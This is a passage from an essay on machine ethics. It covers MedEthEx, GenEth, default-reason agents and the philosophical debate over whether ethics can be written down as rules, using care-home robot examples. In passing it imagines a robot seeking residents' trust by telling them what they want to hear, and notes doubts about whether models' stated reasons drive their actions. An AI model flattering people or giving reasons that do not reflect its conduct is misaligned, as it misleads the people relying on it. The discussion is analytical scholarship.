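| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Refuses a drug that would ease a virus's symptoms, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
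| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would add a few months, having convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. Refuses safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

In case 1, for example, accepting scores (−2, −2, +2) and trying again scores (+2, +2, −1).

The program then used inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical conditions that fit every correct example and no incorrect one. Each case provides one of each, since swapping the two actions turns a correct preference into an incorrect one. MedEthEx found four conditions, and it prefers one action to another if at least one of them holds:

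1. The autonomy difference is at least 3.
2. The differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for good and −1 for autonomy.
3. The harm difference is at least 1 and the autonomy difference at least −2.
4. The good difference is at least 3 and the autonomy difference at least −2.

Under this principle, the doctor should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has 18 versions. The doctor accepts the refusal in 11 of them and tries again in 7.

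The principle seems sensible, and the ethicists had never stated it to the program, but applying it still takes human judgement. A woman might refuse her heart tablets because they make her feel sick. One nurse might grade her refusal +2, because the woman understands the risk of a stroke and is weighing it against a real side effect. Another might grade it +1, because discomfort and the effects of medication are both on the list of inner constraints. The staff would leave her alone under the first grade and try again under the second, and no further rule settles which nurse is right.

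### How much depends on the grades

Anderson and colleagues argued that simple weights could not capture the ethicists' verdicts, and the four cases prove it. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights on avoiding harm, doing good and autonomy. Case 3 requires *a* < *n* + *b*, and case 1 requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*). Together these give 3*a* > 4*a*, so *a* must be negative, which would mean that respecting a patient's choice counts against an action. But case 2 requires *a* > *b* and case 4 requires *a* < 2*b*, which can both hold only if *b*, and therefore *a*, is positive, so no set of weights fits all four cases.

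This result depends as much on the grades as on the ethics. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would reproduce all 18 verdicts. Whoever set the grades at 2 for a fully autonomous choice and 1 for a doubtful one had already made much of the moral decision.

The Andersons next put a principle of this kind into a Nao humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine (*Robot Be Good*, Scientific American, 2010). An overseer, normally a doctor, enters five things: when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how soon that benefit would be lost. The robot recalculates its grades as time passes. It reminds the patient when reminding becomes preferable to waiting, and emails the overseer only when the patient could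 come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

Suppose a doctor estimates that a missed dose could do grade 2 harm after four hours. If the harm grows evenly, it reaches grade 1 after two hours. If the doctor had entered eight hours instead, it would reach grade 1 after four, so the medical estimate also determines how soon the robot starts to interfere.

The robot's principle, as Scientific American gives it, also differs from the one MedEthEx found because it has no exception for fully autonomous decisions. The robot assumes that the patient is competent, and it should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would deprive the patient of a great deal. A doctor following MedEthEx would accept the religious patient's refusal of antibiotics, while the robot would remind him to take them and then report his refusal to a doctor by email. That may be acceptable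 if the doctor then leaves him alone, but it makes the doctor's judgement part of the system.

The Andersons also imagined a fuller version called EthEl, short for "ethical elder care". It would switch between duties through the day, offering drinks until a resident in distress needed a nurse, and returning to its charger when nothing else was pressing.

### Learning what matters from contradictions

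MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties, a restriction that *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) removed. An ethicist enters a case, lists the features that matter in it, grades each one and gives a verdict. If two cases have identical grades but opposite verdicts, the program flags a contradiction. If both verdicts are right, the ethicist has to add a feature that separates the cases or grade an existing feature more finely. The program is useful here because people often feel that two cases differ long before they can explain how.

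In one demonstration, the ethicist judged that a car should leave a speeding driver in control if the navigation system is set for a hospital, but take over from one who is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason. From six such cases, GenEth produced a principle with five alternative conditions. Under one of them, the car takes over if doing so improves compliance with the speed limit by at least 1 and does not reduce protection from imminent harm by more than 1.

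Great speeding had a grade of −2. If the ethicist grades slight speeding −1, the car takes control, and if the ethicist grades it 0, the car does nothing. There is no whole number in between, and few people would buy a car that took control at 31 miles per hour in a 30 zone.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by putting 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains to five ethicists, who gave the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because about 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. Still, there was no question on which most of the ethicists gave a different answer from the system. They disagreed most about patients who refuse treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx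 was built for.

The questions also described each situation in words, so the test did not cover whether a robot can work out the features for itself, as it would have to in a corridor.

### Should a machine rely on experts' intuitions?

All these systems treat ethicists' verdicts as data. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim objected that an intuition is not an argument and that irrelevant details can sway people's moral intuitions. They also doubted that professional ethicists have better intuitions. Their evidence for this doubt is weak, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and, as they acknowledge, does not study their intuitions directly.

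They also criticised the grading of autonomy. Suppose a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false evidence against one manager. To stop a machine from approving this, they argued, somebody would have to grade the violation of her autonomy at −10,001. That would be true if the Andersons' systems added up grades, but they don't. Under MedEthEx's first condition, a large enough difference in autonomy decides the case whatever the other grades are. Still, the objection does show that a scale ending at 2 can't distinguish ten beneficiaries from ten thousand.

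Hooker and Kim wanted to derive rules from the idea that every action has reasons, so that it takes the form "if these conditions hold, do this". They proposed three tests:

- **Generalisation.** You must be able to believe, rationally, that your reasons would still apply if everyone who had them did the same. A thief who steals a watch because he can get away with it fails, because if everybody did so the shop would lock its watches up.
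- **Joint autonomy.** Your plan must not interfere with other people's ethical plans unless they have given informed consent.
- **Utility.** No other action that passes the first two tests would do more good.

Hooker and Kim applied these to one of the Andersons' cases, in which a patient doesn't want to take a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the machine must decide whether to tell its supervisor. The Andersons graded telling at (0, +1, −2) and not telling at (0, −1, +2), and concluded that the machine should not tell. Hooker and Kim replied that telling the supervisor would not stop the patient from doing anything she planned to do, and that a mere preference for secrecy is not a plan. If she would lose some privileges as a result, the institution should get her informed consent when she moves in.

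The advice about consent is good, but a patient could say that she did have a plan, to keep her refusal private, and that telling the supervisor would interfere with it. The verdict therefore depends on how somebody describes her plan.

In Hooker and Kim's example, an ambulance driver uses his siren to get to a meeting with his boss. Whether this passes their generalisation test depends on how his reasons are described. "Use the siren when traffic makes me late for my boss" passes, because that rarely happens. "Use the siren whenever it's important to be on time" fails, because the city would crack down if drivers did this. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is true to the driver's reasons. They accept that a person has to identify it, but their method makes such judgements easier to inspect.

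The Andersons defended their reliance on experts in 2011, in a passage Hooker and Kim quote, by arguing that "thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" produces real expertise. They added another defence in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a collection of replies to other critics. There they argued that evolution has made people favour themselves and their own group. They thought an ethicist considering how a machine should treat us has less reason to do this, because the ethicist could be anyone the machine meets.

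That helps against selfishness, but it does less to stop irrelevant details from misleading people who have nothing to gain. Agreement among a handful of ethicists also doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

### Reasons that a person can correct

In the Andersons' medicine robot, the ethicists finish their work before the robot starts. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that people can keep correcting after it starts. It uses default reasons, which the philosopher John Horty formalised in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). A default has the form "if X, then do Y", and it holds unless a higher-ranked default conflicts with it.

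Their example is a simulated robot that carries parcels across a narrow bridge. It has two defaults: if someone is on the bridge, wait, and if someone is drowning, rescue them. Usually it can follow both. But the only way to the drowning person may lead across the bridge, and if the robot enters a square where somebody is standing, it pushes that person into the water. At each step, the program does the following:

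1. It lists the morally relevant facts and collects every default whose condition is true.
2. It checks whether any next move fits all of them.
3. If none does, it drops any default that a higher-ranked one defeats. If the conflicting defaults have no ranking, it chooses between them at random.
4. It blocks every move that conflicts with the remaining defaults, and the robot's ordinary controller picks from what is left.

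Suppose the robot picks at random and waits while the person drowns. A human judge then tells it that it should have chosen rescue, because somebody was drowning. The program adds that default if it is missing and ranks it above every default the robot acted on. The next time, the robot goes straight to the rescue.

People do correct one another like this, and the judge needn't supply any numbers. But the robot can learn too broad a rule from one correction. It will now push a bystander into the river whenever that is the way to reach someone who is drowning. Baum and colleagues think the robot has good reasons to do this. Many people would disagree if the bystander then drowned, and Germany's rules for driverless cars forbid sacrificing a bystander to save people who are already in danger.

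A second judge might therefore tell the robot that it should have waited, because somebody was on the bridge. The update would then rank each default above the other, which is a contradiction. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to later work. The second judge could avoid the contradiction by giving a narrower reason, for example that the person on the bridge couldn't swim, but only if the designers had given the robot a label for that fact. The designers also specify in advance which moves count as waiting and which as rescuing.

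The same thing could happen in the care home. The unsteady man tells the robot to leave him alone, then falls, and the robot keeps away. A nurse tells the robot it should have helped because he was on the floor. A week later, the woman from room 12 lies down in the corridor for a rest and tells the robot to go away. If the robot gives everyone lying on the floor the same label, it will insist on helping her up.

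Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the first working version. It enforces the ban on pushing people as a constraint and trains the robot to carry out rescues as a task. In simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned its duties from feedback and acted on them. The judge in these tests was another program with fixed rules, so we can't tell from them whether busy nurses would give clear and consistent corrections. Dargasz also discusses how the framework neglects consequences and their probabilities, which would matter if the robot were only 5% sure that anyone was drowning.

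Later work has kept the idea. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) separates the agent's general stock of reasons from its model of the present situation, so that new surroundings can add exceptions without overturning the rest. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies Horty's defaults to instructions for AI assistants. An assistant may decline unsolicited requests from the media, until one comes from a journalist who is also an old collaborator. According to the paper, no fuller version of the original instruction could have headed off that exception. (Whether ethics as a whole resists being written down is the subject of the next section.)

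Virtue ethicists would question the phrase "acting for the right reasons". *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that a virtuous person perceives and experiences a situation in a way that no artificial agent can, even if the two behave identically. That may be right about virtue, but people who live with a robot have a more modest interest in its reasons. They want the reasons it reports to be the ones that control its movements. This design meets that requirement because the defaults the robot reports as its reasons also block its moves.

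### Handing decisions back to people

The Andersons have long held that machines should make no autonomous decisions where ethicists disagree. In their 2019 reply, they applied this to whole domains, arguing that a machine should not work on its own in a domain if there is no consensus about the situations it might face.

A strict rule against using robots wherever human judgement may be needed would keep them out of care homes, where a resident may refuse treatment at any time. It makes more sense to bar robots from making particular decisions, such as what to do when a resident refuses her tablets.

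Hooker and Kim pointed out that a machine may have to act anyway, since "not making a choice is itself a choice". In the care-home corridor, the nurse is two minutes away, while the child is little more than a second away. Asking a person works only if the answer can arrive before the harm, or if the robot can wait safely. Otherwise somebody has to decide beforehand what the robot does while it waits.

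Adam Poulsen, in his contribution to the 2019 replies, suggests giving robots limited freedom within a system that always ranks safety first. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer and choose the speed. If the user is about to hit something, the chair locks the controls and drives itself. This strict ranking causes little trouble because the wheelchair has so few things to decide.

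Robin Murphy, a robotics researcher, and David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, proposed in 2009 to replace Asimov's laws with three laws of responsible robotics:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
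3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to others and the first two laws allow it.

Murphy and Woods address their first law to people, because a robot is legally a product and somebody else is responsible for what it does. They wanted makers to plan for disturbances even when they can't predict which will occur, for example by fitting recorders and deciding what the robot does if it loses its radio signal. Under their second law, a robot could ignore a hacker and ask a junior worker to have an unusual order confirmed.

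The third law is the most useful here. Years of research on aircraft and other automated systems had found that abrupt transfers of control contribute to accidents. The Tempe crash, in which Uber's system left the last moments to an inattentive driver, fits that pattern. For a smooth transfer, the robot must notice early that it is reaching its limits, and the person must be paying attention and know what is going on.

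Letting robots ask for help also requires enough people to answer them. Suppose a home has ten robots, each robot asks for help six times an hour, and each answer takes a minute. Answering them would take all of one nurse's time. The designers can reduce the number of questions by letting the robots decide more on their own or giving them less to do. Either way, they have to choose which mistakes they would rather risk.

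### Should anyone build moral machines?

Some philosophers think researchers shouldn't give robots moral reasoning at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the usual reasons for doing so. Machine ethicists had argued that such machines were inevitable and would prevent harm, earn public trust, be harder to misuse, reason better than people, and teach us about morality.

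van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Their example is Corti, a program that assesses whether a caller to the emergency services is reporting a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the human operator makes the decision. They also argue that if the aim is to prevent injuries, engineers should call their products safe robots. The phrase "moral machine" encourages people to believe that a robot cares about them.

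Fabio Fossa, one of several machine ethicists who reply in Poulsen and colleagues, imagines a very weak but clear-headed patient who decides to stop eating. A robot that kept gently feeding her would wrong her without physically injuring her, so good behaviour requires more than safety. But this doesn't show that the robot needs to reason about morality, because its designers could program it to stop when a competent patient refuses food. That would make it what Moor calls an implicit ethical agent.

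The two sides also discuss an elderly man who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Erica Neely's answer depends on what the robot is for. If he accepted it to look after his health, it should probably refuse, but if it is only there to help with tasks, it should fetch the wine. In palliative care, his pleasure might matter more than his health. The Andersons would resolve such conflicts with a learned principle, but they add that his doctor could have told the robot to call her if he began drinking heavily. In both answers, people decide much of this beforehand, so the two are closer to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's view than they may seem.

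Ben Byford raises a case that is harder for the critics to answer. Some systems, such as driverless cars, act too fast to consult anyone, and a robot with only safety features may do nothing in a situation its code doesn't cover. Alan Winfield, who built the wheeled robots that dithered, agrees with the critics that explicit ethical agents are not inevitable. But he thought their call to halt commercial development was premature because none had begun.

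This narrows the dispute. Designers can build in responses to conflicts they foresee, and the robot can ask a person if one can answer in time. Explicit moral reasoning would be most valuable in emergencies that nobody foresaw, which the Andersons' published tests don't cover.

### What the standards require

Current safety standards handle situations the rules don't cover mainly by limiting where a machine works and what it does when it reaches the limit. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, first published in 2014, requires manufacturers to assess the risks of normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It also covers wrong decisions by the robot, which manufacturers can address by making its decisions more reliable or by limiting the damage from bad ones. A slow, light robot can safely make more mistakes than a fast, heavy one. The standard does not rank one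 resident's interests against another's.

The engineering body SAE International publishes a widely used classification of automated driving. The carmaker states the conditions in which the system is meant to drive, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. At Level 3, the system asks the driver to take over when it can't continue. At Level 4, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, for instance by stopping at the roadside. Under a separate standard, ISO 21448, carmakers search for dangerous situations they haven't yet listed, and keep looking after the cars are on sale.

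But stopping isn't always safe. A two-legged robot falls over if it cuts its power. In the corridor, a robot that stops is still holding hot coffee in the child's path. Its makers could have it turn the tray away from her, tell her loudly to stop, and call the nurse, but they would have to plan for that before it left the factory.

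## Can ethics be written down as rules at all?

Designers can only plan for situations that somebody can foresee. Many philosophers think better foresight would not be enough, because a decent person knows more about how to behave than anyone could put into rules. If they are right, a robot's rules will have gaps however hard its designers work. There are several different arguments for this view, and each needs its own reply.

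### Cases the rules get wrong

Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that laws have to be general, but that on some matters no general statement is right in every case. A lawmaker writes for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes go wrong. When it does, a fair judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if he had been there. Aristotle called this equity, and compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

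McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, extended the point to morality as a whole. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A kind person can reliably tell what a situation requires of her.
2. If a set of rules captured what she knows, anybody could apply the rules mechanically and reach her answers.
3. However carefully we write the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically seems wrong, even to the person who wrote them.
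4. So no set of rules captures what she knows.

Philosophers use the term uncodifiability for the claim that ethics can't be fully written down as rules. Suppose the staff of a care home write a rule that the robot must knock, and may enter a resident's room only if she answers. They soon add exceptions for the sound of a fall and for residents who take out their hearing aids at night. Then a woman whose sister died that morning sits in the dark and doesn't answer. A carer who knows her well might go in and sit with her, or might realise that she wants to be alone. The staff could write a third exception, but the next bereaved resident may want the opposite.

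McDowell gives little direct evidence for step 3. He cites Aristotle and writes that codification should seem implausible "to an unprejudiced eye". He mostly attacks one reason for resisting the claim, the belief that anyone who behaves consistently must be following a formula, even if she can't state it. Children learn to be kind from a few examples and some talk about why each act was kind, then handle new cases. McDowell argues that a hidden formula would make this harder to explain, because the child would have to guess the formula from the same few examples.

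McDowell also denies that we can rank our concerns in advance. Someone who misses a party to comfort a friend sees that her friend's trouble is what matters this evening. She isn't following a fixed rule that friendship comes before pleasure, and on another evening she might rightly go to the party. People don't always weigh one concern against another, either. McDowell thinks that when a brave person sees that she has to act, the danger stops counting as a reason to run away. A planner that adds up weighted penalties, by contrast, always gives danger some weight.

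The best reply is that hardly anyone who believes in moral principles expects people to apply them mechanically. *Virtues and rules*, an essay on this debate, calls the attack on "mechanical" ethics one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy. Brad Hooker (not the Hooker of Hooker and Kim) defends rule-consequentialism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks the set of rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he agrees that working out whether a rule applies can take sensitivity, imagination and judgement. If so, McDowell has shown only what his opponents already believed, that rules are not enough.

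That is a good defence of moral theory, but it doesn't help someone programming a robot. Hooker's rules work because their readers supply the judgement, and a program that only checks whether conditions hold has none. O'Neill (1998) says in *Universalism and particularism* that both sides have also found it difficult to explain how judgement works, so neither can tell a designer how to build it.

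### Reasons that change sides

Particularists go further than McDowell and hold that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on moral principles, even carefully applied ones. One motive, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that brilliant philosophers throughout history have searched for true principles without finding any that win wide agreement. This is weak evidence for particularism, because particularism hasn't won wide agreement either.

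Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, has a better argument, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*:

1. A reason for believing something can count the other way in different circumstances. If a thing looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue.
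2. Ordinary reasons for action behave in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but for somebody protesting against a bad law it may be a reason to do it.
3. Nobody has given a good reason to think that moral reasons are different.
4. So a feature that makes one act better can make another act worse, and make no difference to a third.
5. Moral principles pick out features that always count the same way. Since moral reasons needn't behave like that, moral thinking doesn't depend on principles.

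Dancy's argument is partly against Ross's prima facie duties, which can conflict but always count for something. Dancy asks what happens if you promise not to keep your next three promises. He also thinks that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this gives nobody a reason to do it.

If Dancy is right, a planner that simply adds up weighted scores will sometimes go wrong, because each weight has the same sign in every case. If the designers give a positive weight to residents' enjoyment, the planner will count a man's enjoyment in favour of an action even when what he enjoys is frightening a four-year-old.

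Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge replied that principles can allow for such changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives their example of Kant, who arguably thought that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act when it is consistent with the moral law and otherwise counts for nothing. Yet nobody believed in principles more firmly than Kant. The planner's designers could do something similar. Let *p* be the amount of enjoyment, and let *c* be 1 if it comes from somebody else's suffering and 0 if it doesn't. They can then score enjoyment as

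*p* × (1 − 2*c*)

Enjoyment counts in favour of an action when it is innocent and against it when it is cruel. This fits Dancy's claim that the same consideration can be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another, but a formula that covers both cases is still a rule.

Dancy answers that it is hard to see where such a list of conditions would stop. A promise gives you a reason to act unless the act is immoral, or unless somebody forced you to promise, and so on. He grants that we might run out of counterexamples, but by then the principle would be very complex. He adds that "nobody forced me" only allows the promise to be a reason, and is not itself a reason to keep it. This distinction matters to a philosopher explaining why an act is right, but a program could check both the promise and the absence of force as conditions.

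The length of the list is the more serious difficulty for a designer. If there are 20 features, each either present or absent, and any of them can change how the others count, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. A nurse who judged one combination a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need about six years. So the principle might exist and still be useless to anyone who had to write it down. In practice most combinations would probably fall into a few groups, but someone would still have to know which combinations belonged in which group.

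Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, who devised the example of the two skiers, wrote another reply with Philip Pettit, "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). We learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. They argued that if right acts shared no pattern in the ordinary facts about them, the examples could not guide us and we could never learn the word.

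Dancy's comparison with the word "and" suggests an answer. English speakers understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", although he denies that these uses share a core meaning. They know a range of things the word can do. The comparison seems apt, but if people can learn that range from examples, there must be some pattern in it, however untidy. Particularists can still deny that anyone could state the pattern as a principle. The distinction between learning a pattern and stating it as a principle is crucial for machines.

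### Rules for applying rules

Kant himself raised a different problem in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781):

1. To follow a rule, we have to tell whether the case in front of us falls under it.
2. If we need a second rule to tell us that, we have to apply the second rule too, and so we need a third.
3. Nobody can consult an endless series of rules.
4. So at some point we have to apply a rule without any further rule to guide us.

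Kant used the word "judgement" for the ability to apply rules to particular cases. He thought that people could practise it but nobody could teach it, and that a doctor, a judge or a statesman might know many excellent rules and still apply them badly.

Ludwig Wittgenstein made the problem worse in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits the rule "the *n*th number is 2*n*". But it fits this rule equally well:

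the *n*th number is 2*n* + 2 × max(0, *n* − 500)

The two rules agree for the first 500 numbers and then diverge. The teacher could add an explanation, but the pupil could misunderstand that too. This problem goes beyond open texture because it arises even when the instruction is exact and the case is ordinary.

The obvious reply is that the regress threatens arithmetic as much as ethics, yet pocket calculators can add 2. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it. Other people train us to follow the rule, and we then apply it without interpreting it. McDowell agrees, and adds that we apply rules the same way only because we share interests, reactions and a sense of what is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result needn't worry believers in moral principles, since Kant's followers could be content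 if his supreme principle were in no more trouble than basic logic.

A calculator can apply "add 2" without a further rule for interpreting it, because its circuit produces the answer. But the circuit doesn't determine whether that answer is right. If a calculator gave 1,004 after 1,000, we would say it was broken, because "add 2" means what people use it to mean. Similarly, a robot's program will classify a resident's gasp as distress or laughter without a further rule, but people still have to judge whether the classification is correct.

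Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, think nobody can write a rule that a clever machine cannot misread. They compare machines to sports teams. American football players once discovered that they could link arms in a V-shaped wedge in front of the ball carrier and charge down the pitch. The rules allowed it, but it was dangerous and dull to watch, so the authorities banned it. Nobody had written flair or skill into the rules, and people may not have realised how much they valued these qualities until the wedge threatened them.

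The comparison fits machines that search for new ways to reach a goal. But even if a rule has endlessly many possible readings, a given machine may be unlikely to adopt a bad one. Most people who hear "add 2" never think of 1,004. How often a particular machine goes wrong has to be measured by experiment.

Badea and Artus recommend giving machines values instead of rules, such as the goal of being trusted by the people who train them. They accept that values are ambiguous, but see this as an advantage because it lets a machine improvise. But the wedge was an improvisation too, and "trusted" needs interpreting as much as "harm" does. A robot that wanted residents to trust it might behave like Asimov's Herbie and tell them whatever they wanted to hear. Their other advice seems sounder. They argue that the danger grows with a machine's power to affect the world, so designers should give it no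 more power than its reasoning can handle.

### Is it foolish to keep a rule that is wrong this time?

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that people who believe in rules sometimes forget what the rules are for. In a 1956 article, he argued that it is "rule worship" to keep a good rule when you know that breaking it just this once would do more good.

Defenders of rules usually begin with predictability, an argument Hooker has made against particularists. If the robot never enters a room until someone answers, residents can undress without worrying that it will come in. Dancy replies that we can often predict what people will do even when they judge case by case. That is true of people we know well, but a new resident knows nothing about the robot except its rules.

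Rules also make it harder to justify self-serving exceptions. People are good at finding reasons why a rule doesn't apply to them, and they often believe those reasons. McKeever and Ridge argue that this is harder for someone who adopts a principle before she has anything to gain from breaking it. Dancy's remedy is to look at the case again as carefully as possible, which seems optimistic about human nature. A robot may have no interests of its own to favour, but the people around it do, and a son who wants to read his mother's letters can find a reason why her privacy doesn't matter that day.

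The particularist David McNaughton called moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", partly because he thought they make people inflexible. Some evidence from outside ethics favors rules. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as medical prognoses, with those of a formula or a fixed procedure. On average the formulas and procedures were about 10% more accurate. But researchers can check a prognosis against what happens to the patient, and there is no similar way to check a moral verdict.

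Smart's objection also assumes that we know when a case is an exception, but a robot often can't identify exceptions correctly. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 95 cases out of 100. A robot that always follows it makes five mistakes. If a robot free to break the rule identifies four of the five exceptions but also wrongly breaks the rule in ten ordinary cases, it makes eleven mistakes, including the exception it missed. When all mistakes are equally bad, this discretion is better only if the robot wrongly breaks the rule fewer than four times.

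A little rule worship is reasonable in an agent that is bad at spotting exceptions. The case for it weakens if missing a real exception does much more harm than breaking the rule by mistake. For example, it is worse for a robot to stay out of a room where a woman is having a stroke than to make ten unwelcome visits.

### From "no list of rules" to "no machine"

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied uncodifiability to machines in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. They wanted an objection that would still hold however good the technology became. Their first argument is short:

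1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement can be codified.
2. It cannot be codified.
3. So no machine can exercise moral judgement.

Step 1 is the weak point, but they concentrated on defending step 2. No one has written down rules that pick out a cat in a photograph, yet programs that learn from labelled examples do it routinely.

A trained network is itself a kind of code, since it consists of a finite list of numbers and instructions for combining them, but the argument still fails. If "codified" means "put into rules that people can state and use", McDowell may well be right that morality can't be codified, but a trained network doesn't need such rules, so step 1 is false. If it means "produced by any finite program", step 1 is true, but nothing in McDowell supports step 2. He was writing about principles that could serve as premises in somebody's reasoning, not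 about every pattern that a finite system, such as a machine or a human brain, could contain.

Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, notes that the particularist Dancy suggested in 1999 that neural networks might show how people learn morality without principles. In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small network on moral cases, using the intuitions of 60 college students, and it extended their verdicts to new cases with some accuracy. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if children can learn "right" from examples, the examples contain a pattern. A machine might be able to learn that pattern too.

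### What a machine learns from examples

Graff accepts that learning avoids the problem of writing ethics down as rules, but doubts that it produces a machine we can rely on. He argues that moral competence depends on "moral sensitivity", the practical skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how.

He first considers robots with hand-written rules. Suppose a healthcare robot reminds an elderly man to take his medicine and he refuses. Should it tell his family? That depends on whether he can think clearly, and on what his family is like. If they are overbearing, a call could make his life miserable. The designers might write "tell the family if they are appropriately concerned", but then they would need rules for recognising appropriate concern from people's voices, visits and many other signs.

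Graff borrows an explanation from Martha Nussbaum, who argued that rules can mention only features that recur, while a friendship may matter to us partly because of a history that nobody else shares. But uniqueness alone can't be the problem, because every fall is unique in some way and "help people who have fallen" is still a good rule. Nussbaum's argument applies only where the unrepeatable details should change what we do. They often should between friends, but they matter less between a stranger and a robot that carries trays.

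Learned systems, by contrast, can pick up subtle patterns, but these may not be the ones we meant. Graff imagines a patient with a poor memory who must not eat gluten. His robot learns from examples to intervene whenever he tries to buy bread. When gluten-free bread reaches the shops, the robot stops him from buying that too, because it has learned to react to things that look like bread. Graff also points to image programs that can recognise a panda but label it a gibbon after changes to the image that are too small for people to notice.

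Wittgenstein's pupil had the same fault, yet he passed every test up to 1,000. More tests reveal only mistakes that occur in the kinds of cases testers try. If a robot handles 3,000 randomly chosen test cases without an error, we can be 95% confident that it goes wrong in fewer than about one in 1,000 cases of that kind. (If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 successes would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.) But we learn almost nothing from those tests about how the robot will handle a new kind of case, such as the first loaf of a new sort of bread.

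Graff argues that we couldn't know beforehand that a learned system would behave as well as a good person, though he doesn't claim that it never could. We judge people by their record, but also by the reasons they give and how they give them, and if they go wrong we can ask them to imagine being in the other person's place. He argues that all this depends on a shared upbringing and biology, that a neural network offers no such signs, and that engineers can only retrain it with more examples.

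That last point is out of date. People now correct AI models in conversation, using analogies and questions about how somebody else would feel, and the models' replies include reasons. It is still unclear whether those reasons determine what the models do. (The next section covers evidence on how such models apply written rules.) Graff's standard also seems too strict for many jobs. A guide dog learns to disobey an order to step into traffic, and its owner trusts it because of its training and record, although it never explains itself. The comparison is weaker for decisions that guide dogs don't face, such as whether to telephone the family.

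The argument for machines therefore has a different gap from the one Purves, Jenkins and Strawser described. If nobody can write the pattern down, nobody can compare the machine's version with it. Designers who give up written rules may get a robot that handles more cases, but they can no longer read its rule to see what it will do.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have a second argument, which would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. They imagine a soldier who attacks only legitimate targets, but does so because he hates people of their race. Most of us would still object to sending him. They think a machine would also fail to act for the right reasons, because it can't act for moral reasons at all. They accept that this objection could be outweighed if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

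The comparison exaggerates the problem, because the soldier has a bad motive and the machine, on their account, has none. The sociopath they also discuss, who follows the rules without caring about anybody, is a closer comparison. For much of a care robot's work, this lack of concern hardly matters. The woman under the blanket needs the robot to stop, and its reason for stopping makes no difference to her. But when somebody comes in to sit with the woman whose sister has died, part of the comfort is that the person cares, and a robot can't give her that even if it says the right things.

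In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that ethics is personal in a way that science is not. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam asks an app trained on the work of professional ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps easily.

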